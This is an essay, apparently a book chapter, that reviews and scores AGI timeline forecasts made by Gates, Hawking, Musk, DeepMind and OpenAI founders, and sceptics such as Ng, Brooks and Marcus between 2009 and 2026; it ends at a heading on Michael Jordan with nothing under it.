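During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his reply in full. Gates expected machines to do many jobs without being superintelligent at first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", he expected them to be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not say when the first stage would begin. If it began around 2025, machines would become a concern around the middle of the century or later, much as in the surveys.

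Gates was more precise about narrower abilities. Design News (2015) quotes him as expecting vision, speech understanding and translation to be "very good" within ten years, and they were by January 2025. He also thought that robot tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient "will be solved", apparently in the same period. Robots had picked fruit on some farms by 2025, but people still did most of the picking, and nurses still moved patients.

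Hawking gave his only numerical forecast in May 2015, at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes him as saying that computers will overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years". A longer report by Tech Monitor has a milder version, that computers "are likely to overtake humans with intelligence", and includes his reasons. He saw no difference in kind between an earthworm's brain and a person's, and concluded that a computer could in principle match either. He also said that computers had been doubling in speed and memory every two years, and that genetic engineering would not improve people as fast.

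Doubling every two years for a century would multiply computing power by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A century was therefore a very cautious limit if the trend held, but Hawking gave no reason to think that it would last that long, or that speed alone would produce intelligence. His limit of 2115 was forty years later than the date by which Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI a 90% chance. Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* (2015) treated his latest date as the expected one, reporting that humanity had "just 100 years left".

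In October 2015, Hawking wrote in a Reddit Q&A that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take. He advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. He wanted safety research to start at once because it might take decades (World Economic Forum, *Stephen Hawking*, 2015).

### Musk's reply to the researchers, and his later dates

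Musk discussed AI in private emails with his OpenAI co-founders, but he did not publicly predict another date until June 2017. New Scientist had tweeted its article on the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, saying that AI would beat people at everything by 2060. "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo," Musk replied. "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential." Fortune's copy of the tweet (2022) is dated 6 June, while Futurism's *Elon Musk Thinks AI Will Beat Humans at Everything by 2030* dates it Monday 5 June, probably because of time zones.

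This time Musk was talking about human-level AI by the survey's demanding definition. But he was responding to a headline that left out that the researchers' date was for a 50% chance, and he gave no probability for his own range. The researchers had also stated their own expectations rather than making a linear extrapolation.

Even if progress is exponential, a forecaster can't predict a date without knowing how much progress is needed. If some ability doubles every year, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten years and a millionfold improvement takes about twenty. Musk did not say what was doubling or how far it had to go.

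The press changed this forecast as well. Fox News and Futurism both reported "by 2030", the early end of Musk's range. The headline of International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* (2017) put the date 30 years away, beyond the end of his range, although the article quoted his tweet correctly and added that he hoped he was wrong.

Since 2019 Musk has given several more dates:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected |
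|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than humans | 2025 |
| January 2026 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined | 2030 |
| Most recent | AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all digital work | End of 2027 |

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against the first of these in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Fortune (2024) reported the second and Fortune (2026) the third. The last is in The Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*. It counts against the 2025 forecast, because AI already smarter than people in general would not need until 2027 to match them at computer work. The 2017 range is still unresolved and begins in a little over three years.

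## What the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI expected

Musk attributed his estimate of five to ten years to his contact with DeepMind, but the company's founders told audiences in 2015 and 2016 that human-level AI was decades away. One of them, Shane Legg, had published a much nearer date before the company existed. OpenAI's founding documents contained no date, but one of its founders suggested in a private email to Musk that AGI could arrive within six to eight years.

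### Legg's distribution

Legg, a machine learning researcher, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Before that he was studying neuroscience at University College London and reviewing his predictions on his blog every year. For a decade he had expected "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. On 7 December 2009, almost three years before AlexNet, he replaced that single year with a distribution in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). His most likely year was still 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He added that when it did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

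Legg later described the curve as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has centre μ and spread σ, the most likely waiting time is e^(μ − σ²) and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Legg's figures for these, counted from the start of 2010, are 15 and 18 years. Their ratio is 1.2 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is then about 17 years, or 2027. This curve has 90% of its probability between about 2019 and 2040, a little later than the range Legg gave, so "log-normal" was only a rough description.

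In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. That left a 10% chance for the years after 2050, while the 2009 range had left at most 10% for the years after 2036. At the end of 2011 he wrote that his forecast was unchanged. His central date was the same, but he had apparently not settled how likely a long delay was.

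### Computing power and the brain

Legg's first argument was about hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), and extended the line. He expected about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first machine officially measured above 10¹⁸, Frontier in the United States, appeared in 2022, about two years later than he expected. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help with that too, because researchers could try more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

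Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. One part of it learns from reward, much as reinforcement learning programs do. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand this system within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked. He thought the cortex, which handles perception and abstract concepts, was much harder to understand, and he doubted that neuroscientists would explain it in time to be useful. He guessed that within ten years deep networks and related methods would become powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI.

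Legg had presented a darker version of this forecast to about fifty people in London on 31 October. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach 10¹⁵ FLOPS, researchers would have powerful deep-network algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. The promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make the result safe.

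Legg was right that AI researchers would have computers of that size and that the safety problem would remain unsolved. He was less right about how AI would advance. The programs that improved most in the early 2020s were neural networks trained on text, and their design owed little to new discoveries about the brain.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected in the comments under the blog post. He pointed out that people with similar knowledge had very different expectations, so Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window only if he had a good explanation of why they were wrong. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave dates close to his, though he admitted that they were quite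 likely a biased selection. He wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI.

Shulman's point still seems right. Legg's arguments explain why he put the most likely date in the 2020s, but not why he was so sure that AGI would arrive by 2036. If a single necessary algorithm took twenty years longer to find than he guessed, the whole range would be wrong. Legg himself had called the cortex a tough problem on which progress was hard to judge.

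### Proto-AGI by the end of 2019

On 31 December 2011 Legg also wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. This system would have basic vision, hearing, language and control of movement, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, AI systems had learned each of the separate abilities. Networks recognised objects and transcribed speech, a robot hand at OpenAI had learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs. Nobody had announced a single system that did all of this. With less than a month left in the year, Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that DeepMind had come a long way in building the organisation that its long-term mission required. This is a more modest claim than one would expect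 from a company about to build a proto-AGI.

DeepMind came closer in May 2022 with Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It could not process sound, and it was more than two years late. Legg's forecast was wrong, though by a fairly small margin for one made before AlexNet. A large laboratory could plausibly have built something similar in 2019 if it had wanted to, but Legg had said that he expected to *see* such a system.

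Legg had also said that "we'll be getting close" to human-level AI when a machine can learn a really wide range of games from the images on the screen and carry its understanding from one game to another. By 2015, DeepMind's Atari program had met only the first condition. It used the same settings for every game but had to learn each one from scratch.

### What DeepMind told the public

In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short essay on thinking machines for the website Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) complained that some people had become too optimistic. They rejected the idea that human-level AI might be just around the corner, writing, "It's not." They thought the remaining problems could be overcome, but that this would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power.

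"Generation" could mean a span of 25 or 30 years, which would put the date in the 2040s, or a group of people, who could finish their work by 2028. Three founders who privately expected different dates could therefore all sign the sentence. But they added that the timeline would disappoint the most optimistic observers and leave time to deal with safety, so readers would naturally have taken it to mean a long wait.

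Hassabis was more definite when he spoke alone. On 4 November 2015, he told an audience from television and engineering at the British Museum that human-level general AI was "many decades away" but that the debate about it should start at once (Bell 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*). In an undated TweakTown article, *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*, he said it would be "many, many decades" before there was any technology that people need to worry about, which is a different milestone from human-level AI.

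On 24 February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, Hassabis (2016) gave a lecture at Oxford and again called for an early debate. He said human-level AI was "decades away", where he had earlier said "many" decades. One dropped word is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, particularly since he had just said that deep learning was essential but that full intelligence would also need reinforcement learning, memory and other advances.

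In the same lecture he argued that completely solving reinforcement learning would be enough for human-level intelligence, because the brain learns that way. But evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning shows only that it is one ingredient of human intelligence, and the brain may depend on others that nobody has identified. The argument also does not help predict when human-level AI will arrive, since solving reinforcement learning could take five years or fifty.

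Hassabis gave his best-known interview of that spring to the Verge, the morning after AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol. In Byford's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, he says he had been planning something like DeepMind "for more than 20 years", but he gives no date for AGI. His forecasts are about phone assistants, which he expected to improve subtly in two to three years and to become much more capable after four or five. Phone assistants did improve, but the big step came somewhat later than he expected, from chatbots released after November 2022.

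Suleyman similarly said at the Disrupt London conference in December 2016 that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016). The article's headline mistakenly calls him CEO, which was Hassabis's job. Suleyman's estimate meant 2036 or later, whereas Legg had been almost certain that AGI would arrive by 2036.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Milestone | Time given |
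|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg, own blog | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| 2011 | Legg, interview on AI risk | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 2015 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, Edge | Human-level AI | "A generation of talented researchers" |
| November 2015 | Hassabis, television and engineering audience | Human-level general AI | "Many decades" |
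| February 2016 | Hassabis, Oxford lecture | Human-level AI | "Decades" |
| December 2016 | Suleyman, technology conference | General AI | At least a couple of decades |
| May 2023 | Hassabis, Wall Street Journal conference | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade |
| December 2025 | Legg, company podcast | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| May 2026 | Hassabis, interview with Axios | AGI | Four years, or sooner |

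### Whether the founders really disagreed

Hassabis now talks as if there had been a single forecast all along. TIME's 2024 profile *Demis Hassabis* reports that in 2010 he had a 20-year plan that was to end in AGI. On the podcast 20VC, he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* describes this assessment as unchanged since Legg's 2010 prediction. In a transcript of the same conversation, *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis says that "we" extrapolated computing power and algorithmic progress, arrived at about 20 years, and were "pretty much on track".

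Legg's posts confirm his own part of this, apart from rounding, since his dates were 15 to 18 years after 2010. Hassabis's part is harder to accept, because in November 2015 he said AGI was "many decades" away, which can hardly mean anything before 2045. If he had expected it in 2030, he should have said "about fifteen years".

Different definitions could explain some of the gap. Hassabis seems to set a higher bar than Legg's "roughly human level". He told the British Museum audience that a computer directing films as well as Ridley Scott would be among the last things to come, if it came at all, and he told TIME that systems still needed breakthroughs before they could produce something like a new theory of physics. But Legg has since estimated that getting from the easier milestone to the harder one takes three to six years. If that is roughly right, definitions account for only a few years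 of the gap between 2028 and "many decades".

The audience probably explains more. Hassabis was speaking to people who had just heard Stephen Hawking's warnings and were nervous about their jobs, and he told them he had talked to Hawking and thought he had reassured him. DeepMind's founders also wanted scientists to take them seriously. Legg had noted in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". A distant date was respectable, and it was also close to what surveyed researchers were saying, so Hassabis may have sincerely agreed with them in 2015 and since come to remember Legg's forecast as his own. His statements at the time don't settle whether he was being tactful then or is misremembering now.

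Hassabis's public forecasts moved a long way. In May 2023 he said AGI might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). Three years later he told Axios that it could take four years or less (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He said this reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical path, which suggests that he had changed his mind. Suleyman's forecasts have moved even further. According to a Fortune headline from May 2026, Suleyman, by then the head of AI at Microsoft, expected all white-collar work to be automated within 18 months.

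### Legg's 2028, sixteen years later

Unusually, Legg has kept nearly the same date. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry released on 11 December, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By minimal AGI he meant an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which covers everything the human mind has achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later, around 2031 to 2034.

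Although he repeated the same date for sixteen years, his forecast changed in effect, because those years passed without AGI. The log-normal curve worked out above put about 43% of the probability before the end of 2025. Removing that portion moves the 50% date from 2027 to around the end of 2030. So if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant what he now calls minimal AGI, he had become about three years more optimistic than his old curve implied. If it meant full AGI, he had become slightly less optimistic.

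He also proposed a test that would make the claim harder to dispute. A system would have to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would spend months looking for one it failed. This test is more specific than anything in the 2009 post, and it partly addresses his own prediction that sceptics would refuse to accept AGI when it came.

### OpenAI's documents and a private email

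OpenAI's founders were publicly cautious from the beginning about predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In a February 2015 essay, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that it was very hard to know how close it was, because progress might look slow and then suddenly accelerate. He also criticised people who were sure it was far away. When Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI that December, they wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They reported $1 billion in pledges and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

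Sutskever made a much bolder forecast in a July 2017 email to Musk and Brockman about what it would take to build AGI. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public in 2024, along with many of the founders' other emails. Sutskever thought neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed faster machines, and he expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Within three years, he wrote, robotics should be completely solved, and AI should have proved a long-standing open theorem and be consistently winning programming contests. There should also be convincing chatbots, though none that passed the Turing test.

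He estimated that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use so much computing power that researchers might wake up to find they had built AGI, provided they had the right algorithm. He estimated that finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in which AI agents competed with one another in simulated worlds. Together, the two periods give a date between 2023 and 2025.

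By July 2020 robotics was far from solved, and no AI had proved a famous open theorem or dominated programming contests. Only chatbots were arguably close, since OpenAI had published GPT-3 two months earlier. Sutskever's wording, "as little as", marks the estimate as an optimistic case. He correctly identified the growth of computing power as the cause of most of what followed, but competing agents did not produce the advances. Contest-winning programs came from language models in 2025, five years after his date.

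Altman was vaguer in public that December. In his essay "The Merge", he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley about when people would merge with machines, or be overtaken by them, fell between 2025 and 2075.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is an easier milestone than the 2016 survey's, which covered "every task." OpenAI called the timeline uncertain but promised that if another responsible project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The promise suggests that at least some people at OpenAI thought AGI might arrive this century, though it is not a forecast.

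In November 2018, Sutskever made part of his private view public in a talk at the AI Frontiers conference in California. He reviewed the six years of progress since AlexNet and concluded that people should take near-term AGI as a serious possibility. Brockman gave a talk the same month titled "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" Neither man gave a probability, which makes the claim almost impossible to grade. With so much at stake, a 5% chance within ten years and a 50% chance are both serious possibilities.

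By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than it did in 2015, so in March it set up a profit-making arm, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. When an interviewer asked in May how OpenAI would make money, Altman said that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The announcement gave no date for AGI, but OpenAI planned to license "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft in the meantime. Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI might spend the money within five years, aiming to run an AI model the size of a human brain. This was a forecast about hardware and spending, since a network of that size need not be as capable as a brain.

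The only figure for OpenAI's wider staff is second-hand. In an internal poll, about half reportedly expected AGI within 15 years, or by about 2035, compared with 2060 for the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019. People attribute the poll result to Karen Hao's reporting of February 2020, but repeat it without the wording of the question or the number of replies. It is therefore at best a rough sign that OpenAI's employees expected AGI much sooner than others in their field.

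### Near for investors, far for the public

DeepMind's founders gave the public later dates for AGI than Legg had given on his blog, at a time when alarm about AI was growing and Google had just bought their company. This fits the suspicion that founders make AGI sound far off when they want to calm people down. The evidence that they make it sound near when they want money is weaker.

Less is recorded about what the founders told investors. In a conversation at Stanford reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the 2010 pitch was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and that the venture capitalists were "quite confused". If the founders also mentioned their twenty-year timeline, that would not have helped the pitch, because venture funds usually want their money back in about ten years. Legg's forecast is even harder to explain as salesmanship, because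 he had held it since 1999, when he had no company to sell.

Sutskever's email is more open to suspicion, because he was writing to OpenAI's most important donor and his argument led to the conclusion that the laboratory needed much more hardware. But he made a milder version of the same claim in public a year later, and the staff poll, if it is accurate, shows that many colleagues with nobody to persuade thought much the same.

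The founders' dates could still be unreliable even if each of them said exactly what they believed. People who think AGI is a century away rarely found companies to build it or apply to work at them, so the founders' timelines would have been shorter than average anyway. Participants in the general AI conferences gave the earliest date in the 2012–13 survey for the same reason.

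## Machine learning leaders who dismissed near-term general AI, 2015 to 2019

While the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI were building companies around general AI, several equally prominent researchers told the public not to expect it. They made three different claims, though people often remember them all as having said that human-level AI was far away. The first was that it would not arrive soon, a forecast that an early arrival would prove wrong. The second was that deep learning alone would not be enough, which could still be true if human-level AI arrived next year by another method. The third was that such a machine would not be dangerous, which is a claim about what it would do, regardless of when somebody builds it.

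| Speaker | Main argument | Kind of claim | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, 2015–17 | No known path leads from current AI to superintelligence | Not soon, so no reason to worry yet | Perhaps "hundreds or thousands of years", for sentient AI |
| Rodney Brooks, 2017–18 | People mistake success at one task for general competence | Not soon, and not dangerous | After 2050 for a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people |
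| François Chollet, 2017 | Intelligence depends on its surroundings and cannot grow explosively | Not dangerous in that way | None |
| Gary Marcus, 2018 | Deep learning needs other techniques beside it | Not by this method | None |
| Michael Jordan, 2018 | Imitating people is far off and the wrong priority | Not soon | None |

### Ng's comparison with Mars

Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had earlier helped start Google's deep learning team. In January 2015, in the same week as Bill Gates's comments on Reddit, he told a summit in San Francisco that the worst case for AI was widespread unemployment, not killer robots, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). He soon began comparing worry about evil superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and he repeated the comparison for years. In *Chief Scientist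 at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

He held this view because he saw no "realistic path" to such a machine from the technology he was working on, as he told Splinter in *The case against killer robots*. Almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled, and getting better at labelling photographs does not give a program plans of its own.

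Ng was optimistic about narrow AI. In 2016 he suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. In March of that year he also accepted that robots might be intelligent some day, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). He gave his only figure a year later, when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, which might take hundreds or thousands of years. Sentience means having experiences or feelings, and a machine could do every job in the economy without any, so this figure is not a forecast of human-level AI. It also can't be scored, because he said only that sentient AI "might" take that long and the range is so distant.

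Stuart Russell answered the Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as how far away the problem is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would call it too soon to worry. He also thought the comparison was false, because nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared their work to planning such a move without considering what people would breathe or eat there.

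Respondents to the 2016 survey, taken together, gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. By this rough estimate, if making it safe took ten years, even people who started immediately had a more than 10% chance of finishing too late.

A defender of Ng can reply that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine whose design is unknown. Events since then support Russell's side a little. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by safety, published a way to train programs using people's judgments of how the programs behaved. Companies later used this method to turn language models into chatbots, which nobody had designed in 2017. But the researchers developed the method on the neural networks of the day, so its later use doesn't show that anyone could have made progress without working systems to study.

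Russell's argument did not depend on an early date. He recalls in the book telling a meeting at Davos in January 2015 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Even if Ng was right that it was decades away, he could still have been wrong that worry was premature, as Oren Etzioni was when he read his 2016 poll as reassurance. The "no realistic path" claim now looks weaker than it did. Language models learn by the same backpropagation that Ng used, mostly from unlabelled text, and they do many kinds of intellectual work. Whether this approach will lead to human-level AI is still unknown.

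### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 and co-founded several robot companies, including iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In his September 2017 essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", Brooks (2017) wrote that general AI was possible in principle but much further away than many pundits claimed, and he listed seven mistakes behind the shorter forecasts.

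The third mistake Brooks described is confusing performance with competence. When a person does one thing well, others can usually guess what else that person can do. Someone who describes a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in the park" can presumably also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether it is good to eat. An image-captioning program of 2017 could produce the same description but could not answer those questions. Brooks thought that people were making the same kind of guess about programs, where it fails.

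Models that accept both pictures and text now answer the Frisbee questions easily. His warning is still useful, though, because machines often have one ability without others that accompany it in people. GPT-5.5, for example, could answer most questions drawn from recent mathematics papers but often claimed to have proved false statements, which a mathematician with that ability would rarely do. The argument is a reason not to infer general ability from one success, but it can't be used to estimate how long the missing abilities will take.

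Brooks relied on examples of what machines could not yet do. He said no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models could do so within about six years. He also noted that scientists had known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years and still couldn't simulate the animal. This was a good reason to doubt anyone who expected AI to come from copying the brain, but language models were developed without doing that. Brooks mistook an obstacle to one method for an obstacle to the result, as David Levy had done with Go.

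Another of the seven mistakes is to imagine future technology as magic. Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea of its limits. Newton might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and would not guess that it needed recharging. Brooks concluded that claims about the unlimited power of future AI are matters of faith, because nobody can refute them. This is a fair criticism of people who argue that AI will be able to do anything. But not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to expect them to be low, since Newton might equally have failed to guess that the phone could reach someone on the other side of the world.

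Brooks also denied that advanced AI would be dangerous. He argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing, and that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. Nick Bostrom had already answered the first point in *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a machine may understand what people want without sharing their goals. The comparison with horses is even weaker, because horses never became better than people at planning.

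### How Brooks's dates have fared

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which few sceptics have done, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated them as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 1 January 2050. He also wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability. He immediately admitted that he had made the figure up and might have inflated it tenfold, so it cannot be scored.

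The outcomes below follow his own comments in his latest reviews, except where the table notes a dispute.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks claims success with language models; disputed |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repetition | Laboratory demonstration from 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, by his own account; disputed |
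| Robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right on the first; he has called the second early |
| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Called early as right |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | Right on the first; second open |
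| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | After 2050 | Open |

Brooks's full list for robotics and AI has 20 dates. He reviewed it in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and left seven dates open. He also judged the two 2028 dates, without waiting the eighteen months until 2028. He was right about robots. He has seen no plausible demonstration of robots delivering parcels to the door, and he thinks the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways.

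These predictions were easier to get right than they look, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Brooks admits that he now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when the years pass. The predictions were still somewhat informative in 2018, when companies were promising several of these things sooner.

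Brooks marked himself most generously on his prediction that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models, which became famous in 2023 and rest on a paper from 2017, as fitting his claim that the key work would already be in print. But he acknowledges in the same review that language models are built from deep networks with many more layers. In 2018 he had told a commenter that he expected the excitement to move elsewhere, not deep learning to disappear. His prediction was right if read that way but wrong as a forecast about technology, and he admits he had no idea that language models would be the next thing.

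He grades his forecast about conversation more harshly than necessary. He calls it too optimistic because a language model has no lasting memory beyond the text it is given. But chatbots have been able to save notes about their users between conversations since 2024, so a lenient grader would count the forecast as correct.

One of Brooks's predictions about cars may have been too pessimistic. He expected that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already offers very nearly that in San Francisco, but Brooks does not count it because staff can send the cars instructions remotely when they get stuck. Ruling out remote help was reasonable, but in the same review he relaxes that condition for his prediction about fifty cities, where it makes no difference to his score.

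Rodney Brooks's scepticism was least accurate about language. In January 2023 he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. The first claim was wrong within a year or two, and the second is unresolved. By 2026 he was praising the progress of coding assistants, though he called this a narrow use.

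Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, now gives a rule that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to be demonstrated solidly in a laboratory. Whether a technology fits the rule depends on the starting point chosen. ChatGPT came five and a half years after the 2017 paper but several decades after the first deep networks. To apply the rule to human-level AI, a forecaster must first know whether the necessary idea already exists, and people disagree about whether it does.

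### Marcus's ten limits

In a January 2018 paper, Marcus argued that deep learning was a valuable tool but that researchers would have to combine it with other methods to reach general AI. He gave no date, and came closest to giving one when he later offered to bet against Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029.

| Limit | Example or reason in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People learn "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, from one definition | Models can do this too, but only after training on more text than anyone could read |
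| Learns shallow patterns that transfer badly | A program that played the video game Breakout failed when the paddle was a little higher | Much reduced; still argued over |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Sentences with clauses inside clauses | Overcome in ordinary prose |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Overcome for examples like this |
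| Is not transparent | Millions of weights with no readable meaning | Unsolved |
| Does not use prior knowledge well | Whether a pin stuck in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin | Common-sense examples overcome; building in a known law is still hard |
| Cannot tell causes from correlations | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Argued over |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Reduced when models can look up new information |
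| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Networks read defaced stop signs as speed limits | Unsolved |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees when the data change | Unsolved, despite very wide use |

Marcus traced many of these limits to one weakness, which he had shown in 1997 with a simple task. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, so that 1100 (12) should produce 1100. All the training numbers were even and therefore ended in 0. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but they turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110) because they had never been trained to output a 1 as the last digit. A person would have seen the rule at once. Marcus concluded that networks can fill the gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them.

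Companies largely got around this weakness by making the training set so broad that few ordinary questions fall outside it. Marcus had considered broader training data and thought the approach more useful for images than for language. He wrote that a machine could not learn from any training set how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, or whether a student should major in maths or neuroscience. Internet text turned out to contain enough for models to give sensible advice on both. His defenders can say that the models are still filling gaps between examples, just with far more examples. That is hard to test, because outsiders seldom know exactly what a model was trained on.

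Marcus's recommendation to combine methods has held up better than his examples. In Google's LEAP system, the language model needed a conventional proof checker to solve the Putnam problems. The checker made the system reliable, but the language model came up with the ideas for the proofs, which is more than he expected of a neural network.

Marcus suspected that deep learning was approaching a wall, and in support he quoted Chollet's remark of December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". The winning error rate on ImageNet fell much more slowly after 2015, which supports Chollet's claim about vision. But any test with a fixed maximum score leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. The large advances after 2017 were in language, which Chollet's remark did not cover.

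### Jordan on the missing engineering

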